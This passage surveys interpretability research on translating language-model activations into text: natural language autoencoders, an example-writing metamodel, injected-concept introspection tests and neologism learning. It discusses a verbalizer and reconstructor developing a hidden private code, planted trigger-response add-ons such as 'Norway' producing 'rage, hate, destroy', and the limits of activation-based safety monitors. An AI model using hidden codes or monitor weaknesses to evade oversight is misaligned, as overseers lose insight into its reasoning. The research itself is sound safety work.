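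The verbalizer's statements about a text's general theme were right more often than its specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can catch many invented details by checking the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one description that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the context didn't contain it. But readers can't check the text to find out whether a model was deciding to soften bad news. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer more than the activation contains. It also learned how to write about a model's "thinking" from Claude's guesses.

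The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "blue" whenever the first number in h is positive and "green" otherwise, and the reconstructor learns this rule. Reconstruction would improve even though the input text has nothing to do with colours. Something like this may have happened in early experiments without the imitation stage, where some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose.

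To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact words or their order, but weaker evidence against one that uses the meaning of the words, because "bleu" could stand for a positive first number almost as well as "blue" does. A fluent but false sentence could therefore still encode the vector after all of these changes.

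Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims in the NLA's descriptions by adding 50 training steps in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but the NLA became worse at naming steering vectors they had added. One likely reason is that an added concept doesn't appear in the text, so the new reward discourages the NLA from mentioning it. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

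Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. After the first 100 of 500 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when an author wrote a book or how Qwen solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation replaced details useful to a reader.

What an NLA detects also depends on which layer the activations come from. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. The NLA named the concepts more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24, although it had been trained only on activations from layer 24. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once was more sensitive to the added concepts.

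### Texts that activate a direction

A model can also turn a vector into text that people can check directly, by writing examples instead of descriptions. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, introduced the maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. Given a direction v, it writes a text x with a high value of

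score(v, x) = highest cosine similarity between v and the activation at any token of x

The activations come from the original model reading x, with nothing added to it. Suppose v is (3, −1) and a text of three tokens gives the activations (1, 2), (4, 0) and (2, 1). Their cosine similarities with v are 0.14, 0.95 and 0.71, so the text scores 0.95, the highest of the three. Anyone with access to the model can repeat this calculation by running it once.

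The MAEM is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B trained to translate directions at the original model's layer 42 into text. It was first trained on 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half of the directions were activations, each paired with the text that had produced it. The other half came from an SAE, each paired with the passages that activated it most. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for writing texts with high scores. Neither stage needs labels or a second model to rebuild the vector.

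Researchers have usually found texts that strongly activate a feature by searching a large collection, but the collection may not contain the texts that activate it most. *ContextBench* (2025) describes an SAE feature whose strongest examples in a collection were mostly about recent celebrities. When an optimisation method adjusted texts to activate the feature, the resulting texts mentioned famous people from the past and activated it more strongly than the collection's examples did.

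De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the MAEM with a search through 10 million tokens, using 486 activations not used in training. They subtracted the average activation before measuring similarity. The best of eight MAEM texts scored 0.82 on average, and the best passage from the search scored 0.57. Doubling the number of tokens searched raised the search's score by about 0.025, so if that trend continued, it would need about 10 billion tokens to match the MAEM. The MAEM also scored higher than the search in 12 of 21 languages and subjects it hadn't been trained on, even when the search used text from the same language or subject. An independent language model assigned slightly higher probability to the MAEM's texts than to the passages the activations came from, which suggests the texts weren't strings of odd words.

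De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested the MAEM on 512 features from an SAE that had not supplied any training data. The best of eight texts activated 89% of the features, and for 31% it did so more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens. After 64 attempts, 6.5% were still inactive. The MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of features for topics. This may be because a list feature depends on the layout of the surrounding text, which a single direction may not specify. The researchers suspect that these features are hard for any method that starts from one direction, including NLAs.

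The researchers also tested the MAEM on vectors whose role they had created themselves. They trained small add-ons to the model that each detect a trigger along one direction and add a response along another. For example, one add-on responds to "Norway" by making the model write "rage, hate, destroy". For 32 add-ons with triggers of this kind, 85% of the MAEM's texts for the response direction contained one of the response words, and 69% of its texts for the trigger direction named the trigger. These figures use whichever sign of each direction worked better, and the rate for triggers falls to 35% when both signs are included. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the MAEM's texts named it.

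### Naming steering vectors

De Schamphelaere and colleagues then compared how well several methods identify steering vectors with known labels. One set contained difference-in-means vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench. For the other, they optimised vectors for 119 behaviours to make one kind of statement more likely than its opposite. A judge read the texts for a vector and chose its label from ten options.

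They also tested whether the methods could name the unstated step in a two-step question, and a concept that a passage implies but doesn't state, such as war in a sentence about a telegram and a ration book. These results measure how often the right word appeared in any of eight texts or, for the J-lens, among its ten highest-ranked tokens.

| Method | AxBench vectors | Behaviour vectors | Implied concept | Unstated step |
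|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| J-lens at layer 42 | 85.3% | 71.4% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% | 8.8% | 31.5% |
| Patchscopes | – | – | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| Text written under steering | 85.6% | 86.8% | – | – |

The MAEM and the NLA did not differ significantly on steering vectors. A single MAEM text was enough to identify 93.7% of the AxBench concepts. Neither method was trained on steering vectors, and ordinary SAEs give misleading results for them, so it wasn't obvious that either method would work.

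The NLA did better at naming unstated concepts, but its texts were about four times as long, which gave it more chances to include the right word. The researchers also had a judge decide whether the texts named the concept, and corrected for the judge's tendency to say yes. On this measure, the NLA's lead on implied concepts shrank to 38.2% against 31.4%, a difference that was not significant. It still led on unstated steps, by 70.7% to 51.1%.

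Choosing from ten labels is much easier than naming a vector from scratch. The MAEM's texts also tend to resemble each other. When another model used these texts to describe SAE features, its descriptions covered only 38% of the new passages that activated the features, compared with 71% when it used passages from the search. A few very strong examples can therefore make a feature seem narrower than it is.

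### Description, example and effect

To compare the kinds of evidence, suppose an NLA describes a vector as "the model is about to refuse", a MAEM writes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" for the same vector, and adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests.

If a description leads to a good reconstruction, it contains enough information for the reconstructor to find the vector. But it could still wrongly describe a refusal vector as one for polite apologies. The two vectors lie close together, so the NLA's training would hardly penalise the mistake.

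The example is better supported, because running the model on it shows that the text produces an activation along the vector. However, this doesn't show whether the apology, the word "can't" or the refusal causes the activation. A researcher could find out by scoring similar texts, such as an apology followed by help and a refusal without an apology. That test would show which texts activate the vector, but not what adding the vector does.

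Adding the vector to the model's activations tests how it affects the output. Neither the description nor the example could guarantee that the output would shift towards refusal. As with any steering vector, though, researchers would have to remove the component along it from the model's own activations to show what role it plays in ordinary use.

Descriptions seem to be especially weak evidence about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen questions with a misleading hint and asked a judge to decide, from the NLA's description, whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA helped. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Perhaps a single activation contains little information about what the model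 would have done otherwise.

Anthropic's own assessment is also mixed. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

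## Asking the model what a vector means

NLAs and similar translators need their own training, but a researcher can also put a vector into an ordinary model and ask that model about it. The researcher can add a steering vector and ask whether the model detects anything, or teach the model a new word for a concept and then ask what the word means.

### The injected-concept test

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, describes the best-known test of the first kind. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey derived the concept vectors from requests such as "Tell me about bread", as Gurnee and colleagues did in their swapping tests, and injected the vector from just before the question until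 the end of the answer.

Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. The required order excluded answers in which the model could have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. For instance, when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 began by denying that it detected anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-denial, and then changed its answer.

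Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones made the text incoherent. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean was calm.

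A vector might make the model say yes more often, whatever the question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and "yes, I detect a thought" could be the easiest way to bring it up. Another version of the test therefore let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

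The ability seems to depend on chat training. None of the models Lindsey tested without chat training had a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. Macar, Yang and colleagues also found, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant.

### Naming a concept without noticing it

Lindsey gives an example of a correct answer that would tell us very little. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while adding a vector that makes the word "love" more likely. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would without the vector, and the vector then makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is correct, but nothing in the model registered the thought before the word came out.

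If "love" normally has a 0.1% probability of being the next word, a vector that raises its score by 8 multiplies its odds by e⁸, or about 3,000, which raises the probability to 75%. Naming the concept is therefore weak evidence of introspection. Saying "yes" is more interesting, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for "love" would make that word more likely.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can sometimes detect an injected concept without naming it correctly. They repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple"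 was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald also switched the vector off before Qwen began to answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct concept names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. Both results suggest that the vector gradually pushes the text towards the concept, as in ordinary steering, while something else causes Qwen to report an injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual happened without identifying what it was.

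When a model says it detects an injected thought, its answer is partly due to a bias toward saying yes. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that somebody had injected a thought into a different model as into itself. The same doubts apply to the J-lens test in which Claude named "lightning" as the planted thought, since the added vector itself makes that word more likely.

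### An injected thought or a strange prompt

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for strong introspection. The model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, which the paper calls privileged access. The report must also come from a second-order computation, in which part of the model represents one of the model's states as a state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length would detect many injected vectors, but it would fail the second condition.

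Some earlier experiments fail to meet even the first condition. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict such labels at least as well as the models did from the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. When they scrambled the training labels to break their link with the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

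The injected-concept test meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But in Lindsey's trials, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but tells the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it. They then asked the model whether it had received an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

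| What happened | Answer: nothing | Answer: injection | Answer: manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

On injection trials, the model reported an injection and a manipulated prompt almost equally often. It was somewhat sensitive to the difference, since it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. With another wording it performed near chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injection and nothing, it reported an injection after 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of manipulated prompts.

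Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to anything irregular, and that success in the original test isn't evidence that they monitor their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also names anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. In Llama 70B, however, injections worked best at layer 2 of 80, where adding a vector is similar to changing the input word. This makes it less surprising that the model confused an injection with a prompt than if the injection had been made two thirds of the way through the layers, although Singh and colleagues did search later layers and found none that worked better. They also could not test Claude, because outsiders don't have access to its activations.

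When Lindsey injected a word while Claude Opus 4.1 read an unrelated sentence, the model could often name the word as a thought and also copy out the sentence correctly. In another experiment, Lindsey forced an irrelevant word such as "bread" into Claude's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident. It did so less often if Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations before the forced word, but injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. The model apparently checks earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say a word, even without any mention of injected thoughts.

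### Reporting where the vector is

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoid word bias by asking the model where a vector was added instead of what it means. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label, such as "6", or with "none". A vector for "bread" should not make "6" more likely than "7". The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own output as a clue.

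Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen3-4B identified the position where a vector had been injected on 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B on 44% and Gemma 3 12B on 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. Llama also named a position on more than a third of trials with no injection. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so the size of the injected vector doesn't explain the models' success.

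Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. The 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the answer gives any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one. When they redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the answer most often gave that token's position instead.

This is good evidence that the report depends on the internal change, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Singh and colleagues, because a head that attends to whichever token looks out of place is still a kind of anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues accept this but still count it as introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into a word. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define introspection. On either view, a model may be able to tell that a vector is present, and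 sometimes where it is, but its account of what the vector means is little more than a result of being steered.

Newer tests score these abilities separately. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that process images. To meet its strictest measure, a model must report the injection, name the concept as a thought and not claim to see it in the picture. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models did not report injected pain states.

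### Teaching the model a new word

Another approach is to turn the concept into a word, since language models handle words best. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) do this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They freeze every weight in Gemma 3 4B and add one new token, ~c, to its vocabulary. They then append a request such as "Give me a ~c answer" to ordinary questions, and pair each question with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Using gradient descent, they adjust only the new token's embedding to make the first answer more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the second.

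Like a steering vector optimised on the model's output, the result is a single list of numbers. But it enters at one position, at the bottom of the model, where word embeddings normally go. The model can therefore read it in combination with other words, although it can't write the token.

For each concept, they measured how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the example answers the token reproduced:

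share of the gap closed = (score with the token − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, the tokens closed 92% of the gap on average.

When asked what the tokens meant, the model could often give a sensible answer. It described wrong-answer responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although its training examples contained no descriptions of the concept.

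### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

One token stood for single-sentence answers. When researchers asked Gemma for synonyms for this token, it included "lack". This looked like a mistake, but they tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

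Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, one such word, "lack", captured the token's terse tone better than explicitly asking for a single sentence did.

Plug-in evaluation means replacing the token with the model's own words and measuring the effect. The researchers used it to test single synonyms and longer descriptions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each token.

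| Concept | Token | Longer description | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |

The longer descriptions did well, but they may not come from any insight into the token. The questions to Gemma also contained the token's usual instruction, so its replies often showed the behaviour as well as describing it. Gemini could then have described the behaviour it saw in those replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the token for "like", which made Gemma use the word more often. By Lindsey's standard, a correct description isn't introspection if another reader could infer it from the model's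 text.

Many of the single synonyms probably came from the word whose embedding was each new token's starting point, and training may have had little influence on them. The researchers started the three length tokens at the embedding of "accurate" and the other four at the embedding of "single". The synonyms for the short-text token included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Those for the token that makes the model use "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Some of these synonyms still shortened the answers, perhaps because any request for an "exact" answer does.

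"Lack" doesn't fit this explanation so well. It may be less alien than its name suggests, though, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also leave a lot out. The substitution test shows that the word changes the model's behaviour, but not that the model treats "lack" as meaning "short" in other sentences.

### Whether machine concepts need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need many new words to communicate with AI systems. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human equivalent. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues think the move may have been based on a pattern that people had not recognised. Later, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from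 the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

Even when a model's concept looks familiar, it may differ from ours. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to find. The same advice would apply to a vector called "honesty" or "evil".

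Hewitt and colleagues agree that people may always be able to describe a new concept with the words they already have, but point out that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. If English had no word for "house", we could describe one each time, but we could hardly form "houseboat". The Korean word *jeong* means an affection that builds up over time and can include hate, so "affection" is a poor translation. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen rather than close as models improve, because systems that outperform people will presumably use concepts that people don't have.

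The chess example is the best evidence here, since it involves concepts that strong players found new and could learn. The experiments with tokens offer less support, because nearly all the tokens stand for concepts that people chose and can easily state in English. One exception is a token for answers that a stronger Gemini model finds more probable than a reference answer, a concept that is hard to define in any other way. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the token, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. The researchers trained this token together with tokens for short answers and for answers with many numbers. When they requested all three at once, the tokens scored 0.48 and examples in the prompt scored 0.39, where 1 is perfect. New tokens can therefore stand for a concept that people can't easily put into words, and can to some extent be combined,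 as words can.

### An "evil" vector described as dread

In September 2026, researchers used neologism learning to ask Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about three of its own steering vectors, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They built the vectors with the persona vector recipe. The "evil" vector seemed to work well. GPT-4.1-mini gave the steered answers an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil, and the unmodified model's activations lay much further along the vector on those answers than on normal ones.

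When asked to describe its own state, the steered model produced rather incoherent text, so the researchers trained two new tokens. They trained the first on the original evil answers, which the model had written on instruction. With this token, the model's answers and descriptions seemed evil, as expected. They trained the second on answers the model had written under steering. When they questioned the model about this token and had another model summarise the replies, the summary described something like masochistic existential dread, with evil in a minor role.

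A model could make up a description like this, so the researchers tested it. They told the model to write answers that were "dreadful but not evil" and measured how far those answers lay along the "evil" vector. When asked how to become powerful, for example, the model replied that the pursuit of power is "a grim mirage".

| Answers | Evil score | Position along the "evil" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Written under steering | 92.89 | High |
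| Written with the token trained on steered answers | 80.21 | Higher, by more than two standard deviations |
| Written as "dreadful but not evil" | 18.71 | About as high as under steering |

Text can therefore lie far along the "evil" vector while containing very little evil. We would expect this if the vector is a mixture. Suppose evil lies along (1, 0), dread along (0, 1), and the "evil" vector is (0.6, 0.8). An evil text with some dread in it, at (3, 2), has a dot product of 3.4 with the vector. A text of pure dread, at (0, 5), has a dot product of 4, so a safety monitor that relied on this vector would flag it before the evil text.

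The dread may come from the training answers. A model told to be evil may write like a melodrama villain, talking a lot about darkness and despair, and the difference in means would include that style along with the malice. Hiramatsu and colleagues found such mixtures in their "unsafe" vectors.

The other two vectors gave less dramatic results. The model described the sycophancy token mainly as warmth, and gave "smitten" and "head-over-heels" as synonyms. Answers written as "warm but not sycophantic" still lay far along the sycophancy vector, but their sycophancy score fell from 89.13 to 55.37. The model described the hallucination token as mysticism. Mystical answers also lay far along the hallucination vector, but their hallucination score did not drop much. They tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it, for example by imagining a meeting between President Kennedy and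 aliens, and the judge counted this as hallucination.

The researchers conclude that the "evil" vector is better described as a dread vector that produces evil when nothing restrains the model. The pattern held across several training runs and steering strengths, but the evidence for this stronger claim is limited because they used only one small model and relied on other models to judge the traits and summarise the descriptions. They also had to start the model's replies about a token with phrases such as "Sure, some synonyms for", because otherwise it often treated the token as a typing error. A forced opening doesn't dictate the description that follows, but it makes the model produce one even if it has no information about what the token means.

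The comparison between dread and evil was also uneven, because a single detailed prompt produced the dreadful answers, while five vaguer prompts had produced the original evil ones. When the researchers wrote an equally detailed prompt for answers that were "evil but not dreadful", these lay nearly as far along the vector as the dreadful ones. The dreadful answers still lay slightly farther along, but this small difference fits a vector that contains both dread and evil about as well as it fits one that mainly represents dread.

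The second token was also trained on steered text rather than the vector itself, so its description concerns the vector's effects on writing. A more direct test would compute a separate vector for dread, remove the dread component from the "evil" vector and steer with the rest. If the answers were still malicious but no longer gloomy, the original vector would contain evil as a part separate from dread. If the malice disappeared too, the researchers' stronger claim would be much more plausible.
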